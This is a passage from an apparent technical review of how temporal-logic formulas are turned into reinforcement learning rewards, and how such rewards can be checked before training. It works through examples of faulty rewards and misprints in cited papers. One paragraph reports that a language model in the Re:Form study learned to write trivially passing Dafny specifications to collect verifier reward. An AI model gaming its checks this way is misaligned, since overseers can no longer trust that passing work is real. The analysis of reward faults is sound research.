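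The proofs also cover only the mathematical constructions, not the software that produces the rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues translate formulas into automata with the program Rabinizer 4 and run the learning in Python. The choice of translator matters even if the translator has no bugs, because some limit-deterministic automata accept the right runs but give wrong probabilities when combined with an MDP. Hahn and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to "suitable" automata. A user who switches to another translator could lose the guarantee without noticing.

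Hahn and colleagues also ran the broadest test of the whole chain, from formula to learned result. They applied their tool to 21 models with 3 to 122 states and compared the learned satisfaction probabilities with those from a model checker that had full access to each model. The two sets of probabilities agreed for all 21 models, including a probability of 0.823 for reaching the target in a 16-state grid. But in 19 of the models the best probability was 1, and in that case the theorem holds for any $\zeta$. The tests therefore give little evidence on how to choose $\zeta$ when even the best policy sometimes fails.

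## Motion planning, trajectory tracking and partially observed environments

The theorems about derived rewards assume one formula, a finite MDP and labels that the agent can read, but applied work usually drops at least one of these assumptions. A robot that takes instructions has to follow many formulas, a robot arm has infinitely many positions, and a robot with poor sensors may not know which labels are true. Temporal logic has been useful in all these settings, but the proofs cover less of what the agent does, and several rewards have faults that a simple check would reveal.

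### One agent for many formulas

Training a new policy for every formula is slow. The alternative is to train one policy that takes the formula and the environment state as input. This usually relies on progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what remains to be done. An atomic proposition becomes true or false according to the current label. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ becomes "the progressed $\varphi$, or $\mathsf{F}\varphi$", and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ becomes "the progressed $\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$".

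The formula $\mathsf{F}(red \wedge \mathsf{F}\,green)$ means "visit red, then green". An empty label leaves it unchanged. A label with only *red* reduces it to $\mathsf{F}\,green$, and a later label with *green* reduces that to "true". The remaining formula serves as memory, like the automaton state in a product MDP.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, used progression to share experience between tasks. After each environment step, the program can work out how every task in the training set would have progressed and update the estimates for all of them. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, fed the syntax tree of the remaining formula to a neural network, which can then act on formulas that did not appear in training. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn formula, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if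 the formula progresses to "true", −1 if it progresses to "false" and 0 otherwise.

This reward works only for formulas that a run satisfies or violates in finite time. Suppose the robot on three cells has the formula $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$. Once it has visited the goal, the remaining formula is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$, which never progresses to "true". The robot therefore earns nothing for success and −1 for falling into the trap, so standing still is optimal.

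Changing the formula to $\neg trap\ \mathsf{U}\ goal$ solves this problem, because reaching the goal now satisfies the formula. Moving right then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the move succeeded only 40% of the time, its expected reward would be −0.2, and standing still would again be the better choice. Sadigh and colleagues' scheme had the same problem with penalties.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) handles tasks that never end by returning to Büchi automata. It lists paths through the automaton that lead to accepting cycles, and describes each as a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. It trains the network on such sequences. Given a new formula, the agent follows the path with the highest estimated value, so it can attempt a task like $\mathsf{GF}\,a \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,b$.

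Researchers judge work of this kind by success rates on formulas held out from training. A faithfulness theorem would help less here than in the single-formula case, even if it covered every formula, because training maximises the average return over the formulas drawn, and a network can do well on average while failing badly on a particular formula. The agent never trains on the reward for a held-out formula. The success rate estimates performance on formulas similar to those in the test, so anyone who needs a guarantee for a particular formula has to check the policy on that formula.

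### Robustness as a reward

In continuous control, temporal logic is commonly used to score a run by its robustness. Suppose a robot must always stay within 0.5 metres of a planned path, written $\mathsf{G}(d < 0.5)$, where $d$ is its distance from the path. The margin at each step is $0.5 - d$, and the run's robustness under $\mathsf{G}$ is the smallest of these margins.

| Run | Distances from the path (m) | Margins (m) | Robustness | Average distance |
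|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| One swerve | 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.45, −0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

A natural hand-written reward, one that penalises the average distance from the path, scores the run with the swerve above the run that meets the requirement, whereas robustness ranks them the other way round.

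*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) introduced truncated linear temporal logic for this purpose. Its atoms are inequalities, as in STL, but its formulas apply to finite runs of any length and its operators need no time limits. The agent receives the robustness of the whole run as a single reward at the end, and its sign shows whether the run satisfies the formula.

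They tested this on a simulated three-joint arm. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and in the harder one it had to visit three goals in a fixed order. They compared robustness as a reward with two handwritten rewards, one discrete (for example, 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle) and one continuous and based on distances. A well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness on the easier task. On the harder task, robustness did much better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy. However, they scored all the policies by robustness, which only the policies given the robustness reward had been trained to maximise, so comparing satisfaction rates would have been fairer.

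Success rates do appear for the test on a real robot, in which a Baxter had to place a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then and keep it open afterwards. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 trials. The policy trained on a handwritten reward failed to learn when to open the gripper.

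The robustness function printed for this task contains a mistake. "Never touch the table or the toaster" requires a positive margin from both, so the function should take the smaller of the two margins at each step, but the printed version takes the larger. If the gripper is 2 cm inside the toaster region and 10 cm from the table, the correct value for that step is −0.02, but the printed function gives 0.10. This is probably a misprint, because Li and colleagues used a program to generate the reward from the formula. Still, checking the reward property "the value is negative whenever the gripper is inside the toaster region" would expose the mistake.

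Robustness also depends on units, even when it is computed correctly. Because "and" takes the minimum of its terms, an atom measured in metres nearly always determines the value when it is combined with a gripper position on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper terms by hand and warn that, without suitable scaling, the agent may work on one subtask and neglect the others. Rescaling an atom changes the reward and can change which policy is best, even though the same runs satisfy the formula.

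Averaging over runs causes a further problem, because the policy with the highest expected robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, even though the sign of robustness is right for every run. Suppose a cautious policy always keeps the robot within 0.45 metres of the path, so every run has a robustness of 0.05. A bolder policy stays within 0.10 metres on half its runs and strays to 0.60 metres on the other half. Its expected robustness is (0.40 − 0.10)/2 = 0.15, three times that of the cautious policy, but it violates the formula half the time. Robustness is therefore not a faithful reward in general. Bozkurt and colleagues give this averaging problem as their reason for not maximising expected robustness in their 2026 work on reward machines for STL.

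Robustness is also awkward for learning methods that use gradients, since the minimum and maximum functions have corners. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, replace them with smooth approximations. For the maximum of $N$ numbers, the approximation is

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_N) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta x_i}$$

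The smoothing error is at most $(\log N)/\beta$, so it vanishes as $\beta$ grows, but at a finite $\beta$ it can reverse the sign. Suppose a robot must eventually enter a region and spends 200 steps hovering 0.1 metres outside it. The true robustness is −0.1. At $\beta = 10$ the smoothed value is −0.1 + (log 200)/10, or about 0.43, which wrongly indicates success. To restore the guarantee, a designer must require the smoothed value to exceed the error bound rather than 0.

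Li and colleagues also state that smoothing leaves the optimal points unchanged, and conclude that the optimal policy does not change either. This seems too strong without further conditions. Suppose the agent can produce only two runs, with margins of 1 and 1 on the first, and 1.05 and −5 on the second. The second run has the higher true maximum (1.05 against 1), but the first has the higher smoothed maximum at $\beta = 1$ (about 1.69 against 1.05), because both of its margins contribute substantially to the smoothed value.

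### The price of denser rewards

With a single reward at the end of a run, an agent learns little about which actions helped. Automaton-based rewards can be just as sparse, because an agent may take many steps to reach an accepting state. Much recent work therefore adds intermediate rewards, but these can change which policy is best.

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a small grid. An agent must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. They assign each automaton state a distance from acceptance: 2 at the start, 1 after the first flag and 0 at completion. Their "progression" reward function rewards the agent for each reduction in this distance. Their "hybrid" reward function also subtracts a small penalty for each step that leaves the automaton state unchanged. The discount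 factor is 0.9, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps. The returns for a reward of 1 on completion can be calculated from the same step counts.

| Policy | Completion only | Progression | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, never the orange one | 0 | **0.39** | −1.15 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue flag 4 steps later | **0.14** | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | 0 | **−0.69** |

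Only the sparse reward ranks the successful policy first. The progression reward gives more for one early flag than for two late ones. The hybrid reward penalizes each step so heavily that the agent does best by failing quickly.

To fix this, they change the reward during training. If the success rate after a set number of episodes is too low, the program adds a large constant to the distances of all automaton states that are no closer to acceptance than the best one reached so far. After one update with a constant of 100, collecting the second flag earns 101 instead of 1. The returns under the progression reward become 0.39, 13.85 and 0, so the successful policy now has the highest return.

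Kwon and colleagues prove that, after some number of reward updates, there is an optimal policy that achieves the best possible "task progression". They define a policy's progression by the best automaton state it can reach, however unlikely that is, so a policy that completes the task 1% of the time has the same progression as one that completes it 90% of the time. This guarantee is therefore weaker than faithfulness. The updates also make the reward harder to verify, because a proof about the initial reward does not apply to the updated one.

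In experiments with 10 trials per method, the adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and higher success rates than reward machines with shaping. The tasks included office deliveries, a taxi, coloured balls in a box and a simulated running robot. The exception was the office with noisy movement, where Kwon and colleagues suggest that the agent went to the nearest coffee even though this made the rest of its route longer.

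An older method gives denser rewards without changing the optimal policy. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer assigns a potential $\Phi$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $n$ steps, the additions almost all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

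If the potential is taken as 0 when the episode ends, every run from the same start gains the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change. On the flag task, using minus the distance as the potential adds exactly 2 to every return in the "completion only" column.

The method also preserves ties, which matters if the task is impossible. If the orange flag is out of reach, every policy has a return of 2, and the agent has no reason to collect the blue flag rather than run into the yellow one. This probably explains why the baselines with shaping did badly in Kwon and colleagues' tests with unachievable tasks. The adaptive rewards did better there because they change the objective from completing the task to getting as far as possible, which may well be what a designer wants but is a different specification.

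#### Rewarding partial truth at every step

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, let each atomic proposition take a value between 0 and 1, so "at the goal" might be 0.8 when the agent is close. Their program turns a formula into a monitor, a finite machine with registers that keep running minima and maxima. At each step, the monitor outputs the formula's current value as a reward. They prove that the monitor computes this value correctly and that its size grows linearly with the size of the formula. If a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives either a fixed penalty or no reward for the rest of the run.

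The proof covers the translation from formula to number. It does not show that a policy with the highest return is the most likely to satisfy the formula, which is false in general. For example, with the formula "eventually at the goal" and an undiscounted episode of 20 steps, an agent that goes straight to a spot worth 0.8, behind a wall, and stays there collects 16. An agent that spends 10 steps on a detour at a value of 0.2 and then reaches the goal collects 2 + 10 = 12. The agent that never reaches the goal gets the higher return, even though every value the monitor gives is correct.

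Adalat and Belardinelli measure "task completion", a hand-defined score between 0 and 1, averaged over training episodes. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link arm, the graded monitor scored 94.77% and a true-or-false monitor scored 4.84%. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, the graded monitor scored 58.96% and the true-or-false monitor scored 62.16%. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distance measures can mislead in small grids because they ignore obstacles. The environment's own handwritten reward still scored highest in several tasks, for example 71.19% against 52.76% in a taxi task.

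The printed labels for their cart-pole example also have a fault. The cart should stay at position 2, and the label for being at the goal is the current position divided by 2, with no upper limit. In the standard version of this environment, the cart can reach 2.4, which gives a label of 1.2. A cart beyond the goal therefore scores higher than a cart at the goal, and its label is outside the range the logic allows. The code may cap the value. Proving the theorem about the monitor could not have revealed this fault, because the theorem assumes that the labels are valid.

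#### Reward machines for signals and deadlines

For tasks with deadlines, the memory must include clocks. Bozkurt and colleagues' reward machines for STL start a new clock whenever a deadline begins, for example when the agent must return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target. The machine divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements it is tracking and gives a reward proportional to the weight in accepting states. The current state and this list of clocks and weights are enough to determine the reward.

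Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Few useful policies meet that condition, because each step before acceptance reduces the return. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 50 steps has a return of about 0.61, so the theorem does not apply to it. Their experiments use 0.99 for both accepting and ordinary steps, instead of the separate factors in the theory, and this brings back the bias towards fast but risky routes. A policy that succeeds after 10 steps with probability 0.7 has a return of about 0.63, higher than that of the policy that always succeeds.

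For returns below 1, they describe the expected return as a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction. The way the weight is divided seems to break this bound. Suppose the agent misses its first deadline and meets all the later ones. The formula is false, but only half of the weight has moved to the rejecting state, so the agent keeps about half of the maximum return. In their worked example, a tenth of the weight ends up in the rejecting state and the reward continues at 0.09 out of a possible 0.10.

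The reward machines still performed well in five simulated control tasks. The agent had to visit two targets in order and stay within safe limits, and in the full version it also had to return to the centre after each target. Agents trained with the reward machines reached satisfaction rates at or near 1 on the full version. Agents that received robustness as a reward and had memory of past observations did much worse.

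Part of that gap may come from the baselines' reward, which at every step was the robustness of the run so far. Adding up these values can favour violations. On the path-following task, an agent that keeps a margin of 0.45 for 14 steps and then swerves to −0.10 collects 14 × 0.45 − 6 × 0.10 = 5.7 over 20 steps, while a steady agent with a margin of 0.05 collects only 1. Comparing against a single robustness reward at the end of the run, as in Li and colleagues' 2016 method, would have been a cleaner test of the reward machine.

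This paper also has a misprint. The text defines the centre as the positions between −2 and 2, but the printed inequalities require a position of at least 2 and at most −2, which is impossible. The trained agents satisfied the formula, so the code must have used a different condition. A satisfiability check, which tests whether any run can satisfy a formula, would detect such an error before training.

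#### A correct ranking with a bad result

A dense reward can also rank the policies correctly and still fail in training. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained agents to move a cart with an upright pole to region A on the left, then to region B on the right and stay there. An agent earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed at A and collected about 800 per episode, while successful ones collected about 3,000.

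Under this reward, moving on to B is better than staying at A. At their discount factor of 0.99, staying at A is worth at most 200, while reaching B within 100 steps is worth about 360. The agents got stuck because leaving A meant risking a reward they already had, so checking the reward's optimal policy would not have revealed the problem.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed the problem by adding an STL formula that detects when the cart is stuck, meaning that it stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps starting between steps 100 and 200. The episode ends when the formula becomes true. With this rule, all 10 training runs reached about 3,000. The rule is easy to evade, since a single step across the middle at step 300 prevents the formula from becoming true. It worked because an agent that explores the right-hand side is likely to find B. The researchers chose the rule after seeing how training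 had gone wrong, so it is better described as a repair than as a verified part of the reward.

In a highway-driving task, researchers use temporal logic both to define rewards and to evaluate the trained agent. Formulas over about 10 steps, such as "too close to the car in front for 10 steps", trigger rewards and penalties. Separate formulas over 100 steps are used only for evaluation, so an agent that exploits the reward can still fail the evaluation. However, the balance between speed, safety and lane choice depends on hand-tuned weights.

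### When the labels are uncertain

The methods above all assume that a program can read the labels at each step. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, deliberately give up certainty about the labels in order to make learning easier. If an atomic proposition is the inequality $g(s) > 0$, they treat it as true with probability

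$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s)}}$$

The automaton then has a probability for each of several states instead of a single current state. The reward changes smoothly with the agent's actions, so a differentiable simulator can compute which way to adjust them. The paper presents this as a way to get dense feedback without compromising the correctness of the objective.

That depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose the goal is to come within 0.2 metres of a target, and the robot parks 1.2 metres away. With distances in metres, $g(s) = -1$, and the label *goal* has a probability of 0.27 at every step. For the formula $\mathsf{F}\,goal$, the probability that the automaton has read this label rises to 0.96 after ten steps, though the robot never reaches the goal. Multiplying $g$ by 10 lowers that probability to less than 0.001, but also makes the gradient far from the goal very small. The experiments with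 the later STL reward machines avoid the problem by giving no credit towards an accepting state until the signal has crossed the boundary.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$ instead of seeing the state $s$ itself. Two runs with the same observations can have different labels, so the agent may not know whether it has already violated the formula.

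Return to the three cells, and suppose the robot moves right but cannot see whether it has reached the goal (probability 0.9) or the trap. A sensor then reports "goal" or "trap" and is right 80% of the time. If it reports "trap", the probability that the robot is really at the goal is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

If a program passed the sensor's report straight to the automaton, the automaton would move permanently to "trap seen". In 18% of all attempts this move would be wrong, and in another 2% the automaton would move to "goal seen" while the robot is in the trap. In both cases, the program would compute the reward correctly for a history that did not happen.

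The exact solution is to keep a belief, which is a probability for each pair of environment state and automaton state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s',q') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{\substack{(s,q):\\ \delta(q,L(s'))=q'}} T(s,a,s')\, b(s,q)$$

where the sum runs over the pairs whose automaton state moves to $q'$ on reading the label of $s'$. The pairs have to be tracked together, because the automaton state depends on where the robot has been. Treating the belief as the state gives an ordinary MDP, but one with infinitely many states, so the theorems for finite MDPs no longer apply. It is in fact undecidable in general whether some policy reaches a target in a POMDP with more than a given probability.

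One way around this is to compute bounds instead of an exact answer. In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) combine the POMDP with an automaton for the formula and turn the problem into reaching an accepting region. They then plan by evaluating a selected set of beliefs instead of all of them. They report that the method scales to large problems and gives strong bounds on the resulting policy's performance. The planner needs the transition and observation probabilities, which an RL agent usually lacks.

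Another way is to restrict the policy to a finite-memory controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and moves between them based on the observations. A model checker can then compute the probability of satisfying the formula, as it can for a fixed policy in an MDP. The computation can use the true labels even though the controller does not observe them. But the best controller with, for example, five memory states may be worse than the best policy with unlimited memory.

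In learning studies the problem is often milder, because the labels are clear even though the agent sees little of its surroundings. In another of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' tests, an agent that sees only a 7×7 area around itself has to pick up a key and open a door on a grid. The agent's own actions determine whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, so the automaton's progress is not in doubt. At each grid size, they trained a standard algorithm five times with a reward machine and five times without one.

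| Grid size | Mean reward with / without machine | Mean episode length with / without machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.972 / 0.972 | 12.2 / 12.4 |
| 9×9 | 0.977 / 0.782 | 16.8 / 142.8 |
| 12×12 | 0.979 / 0.197 | 27.0 / 925.6 |

The reward machine greatly improves results on the largest grid. It gives the agent both a reward for picking up the key and a record of its current subtask, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the denser reward from that of the added memory. The framework assumes that the agent observes the full state, which is not true here. The results show that a reward machine can still help an agent with a limited view, but not how well it would work if the labels were uncertain.

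### What the applied studies checked

Kwon and colleagues came closest to checking a reward before relying on it. Their comparison of three policies on the flag task is a test on one example, not a proof, but it took only a few lines of arithmetic.

| Area | Role of the logic | What was proved or bounded | What was only measured | Was the reward checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many formulas at once (*LTL2Action*, *DeepLTL*) | Input to the policy and source of the reward | No guarantee for a particular new formula | Success on held-out formulas | No |
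| Robot arm control (Li and colleagues, 2016) | Score for a whole run | The sign of the score matches the truth of the formula | Learning curves, 10 of 10 toast placements | No |
| Tasks with several subgoals (Kwon and colleagues) | Source of rewards for progress | Some optimal policy can reach the best possible automaton state | Success rate and return | By hand, on one example |
| Graded monitors (Adalat and Belardinelli) | Reward at every step | The monitor computes the formula's value | Task completion | The translation only |
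| Control with deadlines (Bozkurt and colleagues, 2026) | Memory and reward | A return of 1 implies satisfaction with probability 1 | Satisfaction rate and robustness | Only for the maximum return |
| Cart-pole and key-and-door tasks (Gómez Ruiz and colleagues) | Events that trigger rewards, and evaluation | Nothing about the rewards | Return and episode length | No; a repair followed failed training runs |
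| Planning in POMDPs (Bouton and colleagues) | Target for the planner | Bounds on the probability of success | Performance on large problems | Not applicable: the planner works from the formula |

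## Checking the reward function itself

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to expose several of the faulty rewards in the applied studies, without any training. This is the main argument for verifying a reward before training an agent on it. The designer can read and change every line of the reward function, even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

Researchers usually verify the policy after training rather than checking the reward function beforehand. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) places formal verification after training, when a solver checks the trained policy for violations of a safety property. Gu (2024) observes in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* that RL platforms focus on algorithms and training performance and neglect the correctness of models and reward functions.

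Most designers seem to rely on trial and error instead. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their published rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described the process had trained an agent, adjusted the reward in response to its behaviour, and repeated this until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues object that a reward tuned this way may suit only the setting where the designers tuned it. They also suspect that designers train the final agent longer than the trial agents, which would give it more time to find a fault in the reward that the trial agents missed.

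Faults of this kind still turn up during training. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a language model to write formal specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. Part of the reward depended on whether the verifier found the specification consistent with the code. The model learned to write weak specifications that pass trivially, and the researchers then added a reward term based on logical strength. Calculating the reward for an empty specification before training would probably have exposed the problem.

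### Comparing runs before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for rewards, most of which need no trained agent. One check compares the returns of two runs. In the first, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked, which everyone agrees is better. Of the nine published rewards for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

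Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Take a bad run $A$, a middling run $B$ that the agent can always choose, and a good run $C$. The reward is indifferent between $B$ and a gamble that gives $C$ with probability $p$ and $A$ otherwise when

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

If $A$ is the crash, $B$ is staying parked and $C$ is a successful trip, then $p$ is the lowest success rate at which the reward favours driving. Knox and colleagues converted these values into kilometres per collision and compared them with accident statistics. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

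These checks take little effort and they found serious faults, but each covers only a few hand-picked runs. A model checker can cover every input in a stated range.

### MoVEMo: proving properties of a driving reward

*MoVEMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this. The designer writes the reward as a set of automata in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Each automaton represents one goal, such as keeping a certain speed, and each of its states has its own reward function. At any moment the agent is in one state of each automaton, and the program combines the rewards from those states into a single number.

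In their introductory example, an automaton reads a variable $x$ and sets the reward to 1 if $x$ is at most 20, and to −1 otherwise. The designer can then state a reward property:

$$\mathsf{AG}\,(x > 20 \Rightarrow reward < 0)$$

The notation comes from timed computation tree logic (TCTL), in which $\mathsf{AG}$ means "on every execution path, in every state". TCTL and LTL differ in general, but they agree here because $\mathsf{AG}$ before a plain condition on states means the same as requiring LTL's $\mathsf{G}$ with that condition to hold on every run.

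To supply the inputs for checking such a property, the designer adds a simple automaton for each environment variable. Each automaton can produce any value between a lower and an upper bound, in steps of a fixed size. Uppaal then searches all combinations of these values. If a property fails, it returns a counterexample showing which inputs lead to the wrong reward, and the designer corrects the model and runs the check again.

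This check requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves. The input automata do not describe how a car accelerates or skids, but a property that holds for every combination of inputs also holds for those a real car can produce. Leaving out these dynamics can cause false alarms, because a counterexample may involve a combination that never occurs.

Once the properties hold, a program translates the model into a runtime monitor for a tool called Larva. The channels that synchronise the Uppaal automata become event listeners, clocks become timers, and guards and updates carry over directly. The resulting Java program runs alongside the agent, observes events, gives the reward and records which states the agent visits. The designer therefore does not have to write the reward again in the training code and risk introducing new mistakes.

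Mallozzi and colleagues conclude that the rewards the agent receives are guaranteed to meet the verified requirements. This holds only if the steps between input values are fine enough and the translation is correct, which they state but do not prove. For example, a mistyped guard might make the reward positive between 81 and 84 km/h. If the check tests only multiples of 5 km/h, the property still passes, but the simulator will produce speeds in that range.

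#### The racing car

The test of MoVEMo used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake, and learns with a neural-network method for continuous actions. The reward is positive for good states and negative for deviations. It encourages the agent to stay in the middle of the road, drive at 100 km/h on straight stretches and more slowly before curves, avoid damage, avoid getting stuck and keep away from other cars. When there is a car to the right, the reward favours the left side of the road, and vice versa.

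The model has 6 automata with 21 states in total, but the description includes eight automata: one for each of the first four goals and four more for the other cars. It is unclear which goals the six cover. The part of the reward that deals with other cars may therefore have had less scrutiny than the rest.

Mallozzi and colleagues say that checking properties helped them fix bugs in the reward, though they don't describe any of the bugs. They print two of the properties. The first is meant to say that the speed reward is negative whenever the speed deviates from the target by more than 10 km/h:

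$$\mathsf{AG}\,(goingStraight \wedge (goalSpeed - speed > 10) \Rightarrow speedReward < 0)$$

The formula covers only the case where the car is driving too slowly. At 130 km/h, the goal speed minus the actual speed is −30, which is not greater than 10, so the formula does not constrain the reward, and a reward that encouraged speeding would pass the check.

The second property is meant to say that the combined reward is positive if the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road and within 10 km/h of the target speed:

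$$\mathsf{AG}\,(centerRoad \wedge goingStraight \wedge noDamage \wedge (speedError < 10) \wedge (goalSpeed - speed > 10) \Rightarrow combinedReward > 0)$$

The left-hand side requires a speed error below 10 and a shortfall above 10. If both refer to the same difference, no state can meet the two conditions, and the property holds vacuously, whatever the reward is. If the speed error instead means actual speed minus target speed, the property is not vacuous, but it wrongly requires a positive total reward for a car that is more than 10 km/h too slow. The most likely explanation is a misprint, with ">" in place of "<" in the last condition. Checking in Uppaal whether the left-hand side can ever be true would show whether the property is vacuous.

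#### What the results measure

Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with a published benchmark. In each of 100 repetitions, the agent had to learn to drive and complete 20 laps. The averages were as follows.

| | Benchmark, no opponents | MoVEMo, no opponents | Benchmark, opponents | MoVEMo, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (hours) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1312.7 | 925.7 |
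| In the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Without opponents, the MoVEMo reward did better than the benchmark on every measure and needed fewer than half as many episodes. With opponents, it was still somewhat faster, but the car was stuck more often (37.2% against 29.7%). Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the agent does less well among other cars and think the reward can be improved.

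We cannot tell from the table what verification contributed, because the two rewards have different aims. The benchmark favours the highest possible speed along the track, while the MoVEMo reward favours 100 km/h. The MoVEMo reward also has separate terms for damage and for being stuck, and it directly encourages time in the centre of the road. A better test would train agents on the same reward before and after the designers fixed the bugs Uppaal found.

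The benchmark itself gives a good example of what a property check can catch. For speed $V$ and angle $\theta$ to the track, the printed formula is

$$R = V\cos\theta - V\sin\theta - V\,|trackPos|$$

The second term should discourage sideways motion, but the sine is negative when the car points to one side, so subtracting it increases the reward. On the centre line at 100 km/h, a car that drives straight earns 100 and a car at −45° earns about 141. The printed formula presumably omits an absolute value that the code contains. The property "at a given speed and position, driving straight earns the most" would fail on the printed formula.

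### Correct signs, wrong optimum

Even a complete and correctly written set of such properties can miss a dangerous reward. Suppose an agent can take two routes to a goal. The safe route always reaches it in 10 steps. The risky route takes 2 steps and ends either at the goal, with probability 0.9, or in a trap, with probability 0.1. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −5 for falling into the trap and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and discounting starts with the second step.

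This reward has the right sign everywhere. It also ranks individual runs sensibly, because reaching the goal beats standing still, and standing still beats falling into the trap. But the expected returns of the two routes are

$$\text{safe: } 0.9^9 \times 10 \approx 3.87 \qquad \text{risky: } 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5) = 7.65$$

The optimal policy takes the risky route and ends up in the trap one time in ten.

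A sign property concerns the reward at a single step. The optimum depends on sums over whole runs, weighted by discounting and by probabilities, and none of these weights appear in the property. To find out how large the penalty must be, let $P$ be its size and $q$ the probability of the trap. The safe route has the higher return if

$$10 \times 0.9^9 > 0.9\,[10(1-q) - qP], \quad \text{that is, if} \quad P > \frac{5.70}{q} - 10$$

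The penalty must exceed about 47 for $q = 0.1$ and about 560 for $q = 0.01$. A less dangerous trap requires a larger penalty because the gamble is more attractive when it fails less often.

The designer could replace "the reward in the trap is negative" with "the reward in the trap is below −560", and Uppaal could verify this just as easily. But the number 560 comes from the trap probability and the lengths of the routes, so someone has to know these before writing the property. (In practice an RL agent's designer often doesn't.)

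The risk-tolerance check of Knox and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. It calculates how high the trap probability can be before the reward stops favouring the risky route, rather than assuming a value for that probability.

| Penalty for the trap | Reward favours the risky route if the trap probability is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 47 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 560 | 1.0% |

A designer who doesn't know the true trap probability can still see that 38% is far too high. But the designer needs to know the route lengths to do this check. If the safe route took 20 steps, a penalty of 5 would allow a trap probability of up to 57%.

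The check also needs the agent's actual discount factor. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, which they consider correct for episodic tasks. By that standard, the two-route reward looks fine, because the safe route earns 10 and the risky one 8.5. The safe route remains optimal at any discount factor above about 0.98. The fault therefore lies in the combination of the reward function with a discount factor of 0.9, which a designer may have chosen only to make learning easier. Published work often omits the information needed to repeat such a check. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

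An enormous penalty set as a precaution can make standing still the best policy when every route to the goal is risky, as in Sadigh and colleagues' scheme. An agent can also learn to stand still during training even when a good policy exists, because moving is not worth the risk while it still drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Only the final value then determines the optimal policy, so that is the value to check.

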